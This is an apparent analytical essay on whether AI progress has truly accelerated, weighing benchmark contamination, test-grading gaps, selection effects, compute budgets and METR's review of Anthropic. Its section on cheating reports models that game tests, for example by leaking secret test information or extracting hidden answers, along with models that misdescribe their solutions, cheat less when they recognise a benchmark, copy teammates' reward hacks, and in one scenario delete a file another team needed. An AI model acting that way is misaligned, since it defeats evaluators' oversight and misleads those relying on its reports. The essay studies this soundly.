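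Contamination should get worse as a benchmark ages, since people discuss the problems online and each new model trains on more recent text. A new benchmark starts nearly clean. An index that keeps replacing its benchmarks will therefore always be somewhat contaminated, but the total contamination need not grow unless tests leak faster or stay in use longer. Moving to a cleaner benchmark could make progress look slower for a while.

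### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months of its release in September 2025. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a second audit put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

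OpenAI's AI-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531 sound ones. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks, more than the number of sound ones. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, which account for almost 8 points of its score.

Some of those passes are easy to explain, because about 30 tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. That still leaves at least 26 passes on tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. The model may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or memorized them, or OpenAI may have been too quick to call some tasks broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, and their figures leave at least 36 such passes.

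### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Code can pass every test and still be wrong or badly written. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes as if they were real submissions. The fixes came from five models, released between June 2024 and September 2025, and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems. METR did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each fix.

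Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers' grading than under automated grading (standard error 2.7). Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on the models' ability, because they had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

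Whether the inflation affects the pace depends on how the gap changed over time. METR's main estimate is that it widened by 9.6 points a year, but the result varies greatly with the data included:

| Data | Widening of the gap (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Record-setting models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five, without the 68% adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
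| scikit-learn problems only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx problems only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest problems only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

METR calls this weak evidence that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the automated ones. It is even weaker evidence that score inflation is growing, because the gap would have widened even if the maintainers had always rejected the same share of passing fixes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. The five models' average pass rate was 56%, so the 24.2-point gap means the maintainers rejected about 43% of passing fixes, after the adjustment. If they had rejected 43% from every model, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year because more fixes passed, which is slightly more than METR measured.

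The study therefore gives no sign that passing fixes became more likely to be rejected between mid-2024 and late 2025. If the rejection rate is constant, test scores overstate every year's gain by the same factor, which makes progress look too fast but can't make it appear to accelerate. METR also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the automated tests don't measure.

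But when the results are converted into time horizons, scores do seem to rise faster than ability. In the 15 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 50 by the automated tests, but only from 2 minutes to 8 by the maintainers' judgment. The first doubled about every four months and the second about every eight. However, METR's interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months in one direction to 2 months in the other, because SWE-bench Verified covers too narrow a range of task lengths for a precise estimate.

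The study can't compare inflation before and after April 2024, when the index's trend bends, because its oldest model came out two months later. It also ends just before the second acceleration begins.

### New questions of the same kind

Another way to measure inflation is to write new questions that closely match a public test and compare the scores. In a study published in May 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The strongest models showed little or no drop. The study came out too early to measure inflation after the bend.

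Such a comparison would show that inflation is growing only if scores dropped more for newer models than for older ones. METR found this pattern when it checked its own tasks. Leaving out the public ones lowered the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 far more than those of most other models. But this is one model, and a handful of tasks caused nearly all of the drop.

Testing with new questions is also better for detecting memorized answers than for detecting practice on the same type of question. If a company has trained a model on thousands of short coding problems with automatic tests, the model will do well on new problems of that type too. Its scores on old and new problems would show no gap, even if it had improved much less at other programming work.

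### Training towards the test

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could easily raise its models' time horizons, perhaps without meaning to, by training heavily on the topics of METR's few one-to-four-hour tasks, which are public. This training would improve the models' results on METR's chart more than their general ability. The post shows that this is possible, but not that any company did it.

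Training can resemble the tests even when a company isn't trying to raise its scores, because the checkable problems that suit reinforcement learning also make up most benchmarks. Reasoning training made practice on such problems far more common from autumn 2024 on. Of all the sources of score inflation, there is therefore the clearest reason to think this one grew when measured progress sped up.

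It is also the hardest to separate from real progress. Scores on checkable tasks would rise faster from late 2024 whether the models were becoming better programmers or only better at problems with automatic tests. METR's maintainer study helps distinguish the two because maintainers judged the same fixes by a different standard. If the models had mostly learned to pass tests, the share of passing fixes that maintainers accepted should have fallen as reasoning training spread. The trend in the gap shows no sign of this, though five models are too few to rule out a modest fall.

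### Cheating on graded tasks

Some models raise their scores by breaking the rules. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more frequent cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

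METR normally scores runs in which a model cheats as failures. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours under this rule. Counting the runs as successes would have raised the estimate about tenfold, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so changing the scoring rule has the same effect on the estimate as about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

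Scoring detected cheating as failure can also make a score too low, since a model gets no credit for cheating on a task it could have solved honestly. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a suite but cheats on a random fifth of the suite, and cheating always fools the automatic grader. If evaluators catch 90% of the cheating, the model scores 42%. If they catch half, it scores 50%, the same as if it had never cheated. If they catch only 10%, it scores 58%. More cheating therefore inflates the trend only if evaluators miss much of it.

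Scores probably do rise faster than ability in some cases. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, urged evaluators to search the transcripts of AI agents' runs for cheating and publish what they find. When NIST searched its own older transcripts, it found, for instance, that agents working on SWE-bench Verified had obtained information that the benchmark's designers had not meant them to have. NIST confirmed each reported case by hand but warned that it might have missed others.

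#### Do newer models cheat more?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes it, the test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one of them, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates differ enormously between models:

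| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%). The scenarios also test safety rather than capability, so a cheating rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's benchmark score is false. Still, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. If models are now cheating less on capability tests too, recent progress may be slightly better than the scores suggest.

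Low rates of cheating in tests may not carry over to other settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task built to tempt models. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for Fable 5.1. A model that cheats less when it recognizes a test is a problem for safety, but cheating inflates its scores less. A greater worry for measurement is that peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grader errors, because the model had described its solutions falsely. The results are tentative, as peralice says.

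Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents working in teams were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Evaluators can therefore change the amount of cheating by changing their prompts or letting agents work together, even if the models stay the same. Nobody has run the same cheating test, with the same prompts, on the leading models of every year since 2023, so there is no trend to compare with the index.

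### How much inflation the bend would need

To explain all of the acceleration that began in 2024, score inflation would have had to add about 7 index points a year, or nearly 12 by late 2025. In the middle of the score range, 12 index points correspond to almost 60 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and a little over 20 on one as shallow as WeirdML. The six percentage points that GPT-5.2 may have gained from memorization on nearly impossible problems would correspond to between one and three index points. Contamination of that size on every benchmark would explain at most a quarter of the extra gain, and less if earlier models were also contaminated.

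Researchers have shown that score inflation exists and is large on coding benchmarks, but not that it has grown since 2024. METR's maintainer study, which comes closest to measuring a change, is consistent with a constant rate of inflation, and many of the known faults in the tests lower scores. If inflation has grown, the most plausible cause is training that resembles the tests. Checking whether it has grown would require repeating METR's study with models from before April 2024 and after October 2025, with the same maintainers judging both groups.

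## Does the choice of models, dates and budgets create the speed-up?

Even if every score is accurate, the trend depends on which scores an analyst compares. The analyst has to decide which models to plot, when the trend line starts, where its slope may change, and whether to compare models that spend hundreds of dollars on a task with models that spend five. Any of these decisions can make progress look faster than it is, but only some can make it appear to speed up.

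### The best of many entries

Trend lines for AI are usually fitted only to record-setting models, which were 17 of 149 in Epoch AI's case. Leaving out the rest makes sense because companies also release small, cheap models that reveal little about the limits of the technology. But if several models are equally good, the one that sets the record probably scored too high by luck.

Suppose that every model has a true ability of 100 points and that noise shifts each score by about 2 points (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2). The more models there are, the higher the best score is likely to be:

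| Equally good models tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 101.7 |
| 10 | 103.1 |
| 30 | 104.1 |
| 100 | 105.0 |

If the number of models roughly triples every year and all of them are equally good, luck alone raises the record by 1.7 points, then 1.4, then 1.0, then 0.9. Luck makes progress look faster than it is, but it adds less each year. It could make progress appear to speed up only if companies suddenly began to release far more models.

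Luck is also much too weak to explain the bend in 2024. By late 2025 the record was nearly 12 points above the old trend. With noise of 2 points, it would take hundreds of millions of equally good models to gain that much by luck. With noise of 4 points, it would take more than 400, but Epoch AI had only 149 models, and most were well below the record. The acceleration also held when Epoch AI counted the main numbered releases whether or not they set a record.

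### Variants that nobody else sees

A company can also pick its luckiest model before publishing any score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. The researchers analyzed data on two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

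Singh and colleagues estimated that testing 20 variants adds about 50 rating points, and showed that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one this way. On a chess-type scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of contests. Some of the gain may be real, since variants differ and a company may be releasing its best one. The rest is luck, which doesn't benefit users.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose that their frustration with the Arena prompted the study. They recommend that it publish every score and limit each company to about three private variants at a time.

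Private testing gives a company a one-time gain rather than a faster rate of improvement. By the arithmetic used in the table, if testing 20 variants adds 50 points, testing 400 would add only about 30 more. The practice can distort a comparison between two companies, or between a company's last model and its next, but it can't sustain a steep trend for two years.

Time horizons leave less room for this kind of selection because METR runs the tests itself, six times per task, and publishes an estimate for any public model once it trusts the number. But METR has limited staff and tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the line on the chart stays too low until the next record and then rises too steeply.

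### When the leader changes

The record can also speed up without any luck, when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader. Suppose company A starts at 100 points and gains 8 a year, while company B starts at 84 and gains 16. After two years both are at 116, and B leads from then on. The record then rises by 16 points a year instead of 8, although neither company has changed its pace. If every company improves at a constant rate, the record can speed up but never slow down, because a slower company never overtakes a faster one.

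This is fine if the question is how quickly the best available model improves, but it is a mistake to infer from it that somebody's research has sped up.

A total behaves in much the same way as a record. Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, and he added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. An invented example with constant growth at both companies comes close to Todd's figures:

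| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that triples every year | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Company that grows tenfold every year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 110 | 400 | 1,900 | 12,700 |
| Growth of the total | | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

The change in shares explains only part of the speed-up, since the real total went from 4.7-fold to 8-fold growth and the example only reaches 6.7-fold. Anthropic's own growth had also sped up. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualized rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted this could last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. He left open whether the industry would settle at Anthropic's usual pace or fall back to OpenAI's.

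### Where the line starts and where it bends

On Epoch AI's index, the record score was 104 in December 2021, 126 in March 2023, 127 in April 2024 and 154 in November 2025. The average pace up to November 2025 was about 13 points a year when measured from December 2021, 10 from March 2023 and 17 from April 2024.

The starting point matters even more for a speed-up, because it also determines the old pace. The record rose by only one point between March 2023 and April 2024. Progress after April 2024 was more than 15 times as fast as in that year, but 1.7 times as fast as over the whole period from December 2021 to April 2024. GPT-4 accounts for most of the difference, because it was so far ahead of other models in March 2023 that the record barely rose over the next year.

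Looking for the bend after seeing the data creates another bias. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of finding a bend at any particular date when there is none. Someone who tries ten dates, far enough apart to give independent results, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false bend (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates. Most were so close together that they gave nearly the same result, so they count as far fewer than 5,000 independent tries, but the search still makes a false bend more likely.

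Analysts can avoid this by taking the date from outside the data, such as the release of the first reasoning model in September 2024, or by picking a date and then waiting for new models. Something like the latter has happened for the second acceleration. Anthropic found a near doubling with a bend at Opus 4.5, and it held up in METR's figures, which include about half a year of further models. If a few lucky scores had produced the bend, it should have shrunk as more scores came in.

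### Expensive runs and cheap ones

AI models usually do better on a task when they can use more computing power. If last year's model had $5 of computing power per task and this year's has $50, part of the improvement comes from the larger budget.

Rising budgets could create a false acceleration. Suppose that the time horizon doubles twice a year at a fixed budget, and that every tenfold increase in the budget adds one more doubling. If budgets start to grow tenfold a year in the autumn of 2024, the horizon begins to double three times a year. The measured pace rises by half, even though the models improve no faster at a fixed budget. The timing would roughly fit, since reasoning models, which spend more on each answer, appeared around then.

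Ord worries that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending. This would be the case if the cost of running AI agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. The trend would then show what is possible rather than what is practical, as Formula 1 does for cars. Ord proposes tracking an hourly cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for that task.

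Higher spending per task doesn't by itself show that larger budgets created the speed-up. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs rise: models now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and models may spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour. If one agent does a one-hour job for $5 and a later agent does an eight-hour job for $40, both cost 5% of the human price, so the growth from one hour to eight is real. If the later agent needs $400, it costs half the human price, and some of the growth may come from the larger budget.

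METR's data point to the first reason. Across successive leading models, the cost of a run at the model's own 50% horizon has not risen as a share of the human cost. Among the tasks that models complete, longer ones also don't cost more relative to the human cost than shorter ones. When spending on each task is capped at 1/32 of the human cost ($25 for an eight-hour job at $100 an hour), the horizon still doubles about every three months, almost as fast as without the cap.

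This is good evidence that rising budgets do not explain why the recent trend is steep. It is weaker evidence about the bend in 2024, because testing that would require comparing the capped trend before and after the bend.

Budgets may matter more for open-ended work, where an agent can always spend more. For such work, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the amount one can spend on an agent before it becomes more expensive than people. This would remove the problem of choosing a budget, because the budget is part of the measure. The Decoder reports that individual models had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars on NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model faster, on which people had done an estimated $250,000 worth of work. METR tested only five models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.8, so there is no trend yet.

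### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these choices matter more for the acceleration since October 2025, because most of the evidence for it comes from one company. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public.

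According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use within the company. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

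METR's main estimate compares the growth of the AECI since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The index grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. When METR varied the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The interval covers noise in the data only if METR's main analysis is right. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate changes when the analysis changes, and at the low end there is hardly any speed-up. Each of those alternative estimates is also noisy, so the full uncertainty is wider than either range.

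METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the real acceleration could be smaller. It also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Saturation usually hides progress, so it more likely makes the recent pace look too low. Todd's best guess is that the AECI has more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index. If so, Anthropic measures itself largely on the skills it works hardest to improve, and 1.9 may be too high for its models' general abilities.

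#### One company or all of them

METR's speed-up fell from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR's line for Anthropic now rises by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). If the new pace is the same in both comparisons, the old pace was about 15 points a year for Anthropic alone and about 21 for all developers.

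Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations of the gap from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the company was improving faster before October 2025 than its index shows, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then exaggerate AI progress before October 2025, and Anthropic's models would be the better guide. METR's public data don't show which explanation is right.

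The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a third in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active after METR's report came out, by looking at each company's best models separately on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI then led for a while. Anthropic's trend didn't steepen until late 2025. The increase was by about the same factor, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

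On this account, each company sped up once. The industry's pace doubled in 2024, and Anthropic, which had missed that speed-up, doubled its pace in 2025. The record itself would have sped up in 2025 only by the difference between Anthropic's new pace and OpenAI's, which is roughly consistent with a figure of 1.4. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the two doublings and conclude that AI now improves about four times as fast as in 2023.

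nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's bend is simply large-scale reasoning training arriving late. That would remove the main reason for thinking that AI-assisted research caused it. The difficulty is that Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation needs a reason why the effect took another eight months to appear. Anthropic may have scaled up the training only later, but outsiders can't see when it did. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. The evidence for that is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

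#### Models that Anthropic has not released

The AECI includes models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change of pace before or after it. The unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising steeply after the jump. Including the latest of them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

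Part of that increase could come from dates. A public model appears on the chart at its release date, which may be weeks or months after the company finished it, while an unreleased model appears without that delay. If analysts date the old models by release and the newest ones by completion, progress seems to speed up when the dating changes. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is about 3 points over a year. At the recent pace, dating the newest models about six weeks earlier would be enough to produce it.

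dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different models and different lines. With a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, the pace after the jump is 1.63 times the old one. If the steeper line starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, it is 1.69 times. The results so far are:

| Analysis | Speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025, unless stated |
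|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Without the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 after the jump |
| dprkay, new slope ten weeks after the jump | 1.69 after the delay |

The speed-up on the chart doesn't come from comparing the large, expensive Mythos models with the smaller Opus models before them. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent line got steeper, at 34.8 points a year. That pace can't last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos ones. dprkay thinks it is partly a catch-up effect, with Anthropic using Mythos to train its smaller models.

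dprkay's own view is that the pace has doubled only recently and was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. The post also leaves open that all of this is noise that happens to fit what people expected. The lines run through few models with wide error bars, and someone who draws enough of them will find one to support almost any story.

#### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

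Outsiders can therefore redraw the line through the AECI scores, as dprkay did, but they can't test METR's explanation of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, it answers the most obvious worry about unequal budgets, but nobody else can confirm it. Readers can't weigh the rival explanations either. dprkay notes that the public can read one quoted Anthropic researcher's favored interpretation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

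The redactions aren't evidence that the number is too high. METR saw the hidden evidence and still settled on about twofold, and Mowshowitz infers from this that the public argument is the weaker part of METR's case. But METR depends on companies for access, and it says it could lose some of that access in future if it criticizes redactions.

A second document, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), shows how much can depend on rounding. It covers the dangers of automated AI research, among others. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, although it considered a factor above two plausible.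 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Because Anthropic has to report whether the number is above or below two, it has a reason to care which models, dates and indicators go into the calculation.

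### Which choices could remove the speed-up

None of these choices is enough to explain the acceleration in 2024. Luck among record-setters has too small an effect, private variants give a one-off gain, and changing the starting date affects the size of the speed-up far more than whether there is one. The most serious problem is searching for a breakpoint in a series of only 17 records, but the release of the first reasoning model provides a date that doesn't depend on that search. The leader's identity still matters for interpreting the acceleration because, if nostalgebraist is right, it was mainly OpenAI that sped up in 2024.

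The acceleration since October 2025 is more fragile because reasonable choices can combine to lower the estimate. Including all developers lowers it from 1.9 to 1.4, while leaving out only the latest unreleased models lowers the 1.9 by about a tenth. If leaving out those models has the same proportional effect on the industry-wide estimate, the two changes together give about 1.25. METR's interval for its main estimate starts about a fifth below the central figure, and an interval starting the same proportion below 1.25 would include 1, which means no speed-up.

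Even so, 1.25 isn't the best estimate, because it leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models, which are the best evidence about the most recent months. Those models belong in any comparison meant to show whether Anthropic itself has sped up, and most analyses put that speed-up between 1.6 and 1.9. The more relevant figure for whether AI as a whole has sped up again is 1.4, though the true value could easily be 1. Internal scores from OpenAI or Google, with every model dated by when the company finished it, would do more to settle this than fitting another trend line to Anthropic's data.

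## Can experts' sense of speed be trusted?

The index and the time horizon come from test scores, so experts' impressions can't affect them. But people also rely on impressions for questions that can't be answered from the scores. Researchers remember some years as faster than others, engineers estimate how much more they get done with AI, and forecasters predict what will happen next. These judgments can go wrong in different ways, so evidence that people exaggerate in one doesn't show that they exaggerate in the others.

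### Which years felt fastest

Recency bias is the tendency to think the latest period was the fastest because recent advances are vivid and older ones have come to seem ordinary. Suppose a field makes one advance a year for six years, all equally important, and each advance seems 10% less important with each passing year. The last three advances will seem 37% more important in total than the first three, although the pace never changed.

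The survey that comes closest to testing AI researchers' sense of past pace is ten years old. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, with 352 responses (21% of those contacted). Asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their career, 67% said the second and 10% said the first. A table in the paper's supplement gives slightly different figures of 65% and 11%, with 24% seeing about the same pace in both.

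The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Respondents had plenty of real progress to remember from the later period, when deep learning spread through the field and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, about two months before the survey began.

The economist Robin Hanson got more sober answers from experts with longer experience. Between 2012 and 2017, he informally asked about 15 of them how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years. The forecasting research group AI Impacts lists the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page it kept updating. Nine of the experts commented on pace. Four said progress was getting faster, three said it was steady, and two said it was slowing down.

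This disagrees with the 2016 survey less than it seems to. If two-thirds of all experts would say "faster", a random sample of nine would still include four or fewer who say so about 14% of the time. The answers also differ by year. All three experts who answered in 2012 reported no acceleration, those who answered in 2014 and 2015 were evenly split, and both who answered in 2016 reported acceleration. We would expect this pattern if deep learning sped up the field in those years, but the experts also came from different subfields, which may explain it just as well.

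Real acceleration would lead most researchers to say that progress has been faster lately, but so would steady progress combined with recency bias. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how researchers answer when progress is steady. If two-thirds of them also say "faster" then, we can't infer anything about the pace from the 2016 result. Hanson's answers from 2012 suggest that experts don't always say "faster", but three answers are weak evidence.

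#### How direct the evidence of bias is

Nobody seems to have tested AI experts for recency bias directly, for example by asking them to compare two past periods whose pace is known. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) comes closest, by comparing newer and more experienced researchers. The 2016 survey had also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their subfield had come since they joined it. An answer of one fifth from someone who joined five years ago implies another 20 years at the same pace.

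Newcomers' answers implied a much earlier date than veterans' answers, though the dates would be about the same if progress were steady and everyone judged it accurately. Counting from 2020, the median answer implied 24 more years among people with less than ten years in their subfield, 86 among those with at least ten, and 142 among the eight people with at least twenty. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case the veterans' averages include many slow years. Or newcomers may overestimate how significant the progress is.

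The second explanation is a bias, but not quite recency bias. If experts simply forgot old advances, the effect should be strongest among veterans, who have the most to forget. If the memory of each advance faded by 10% a year, the second half of a twenty-year career would seem almost three times as productive as the first. Yet Hanson's veterans reported acceleration less often than the 2016 respondents, who were mostly junior. Recency bias should also make newer advances seem larger, but GPT-5 is commonly seen as a smaller step than GPT-4, although the index of Ho and colleagues made it the larger one.

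It is reasonable to suspect that recency bias affects experts' sense of speed, but there is no basis for estimating its size. If people always feel that the last few years were the fastest, the feeling is informative only when it becomes more common.

Recent surveys don't settle this because they mostly ask about the future. METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at various research tasks by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) presented a panel's views on when a "rapid AI progress" scenario might arrive. Asking the 2016 question again every year, preferably of the same people, would be an inexpensive way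 to learn whether experts' sense of speed has changed.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

People's judgments of their own productivity are easier to check, because researchers can time their work. At METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks were real bug reports and feature requests that took about two hours each.

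The developers first listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, by a simulated coin toss, to allow or forbid AI. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard, so a consistent difference in completion time should come from the AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

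| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers' own estimate implies 48 minutes. Even after the study, their estimate was almost as optimistic as their forecast.

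The slowdown may be specific to this setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models. The gap between perceived and measured productivity is more relevant here. The developers thought they produced 1.25 times as much per hour with AI as without it, but they produced 0.84 times as much, so they overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

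#### Why the second trial is hard to read

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero effect.

METR believes AI actually helped by more than this, because the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One participant said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks assigned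 by coin toss to be done without AI.

A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%. If the developer leaves out three of the four tasks where AI saves 60%, the measured saving drops to 13%.

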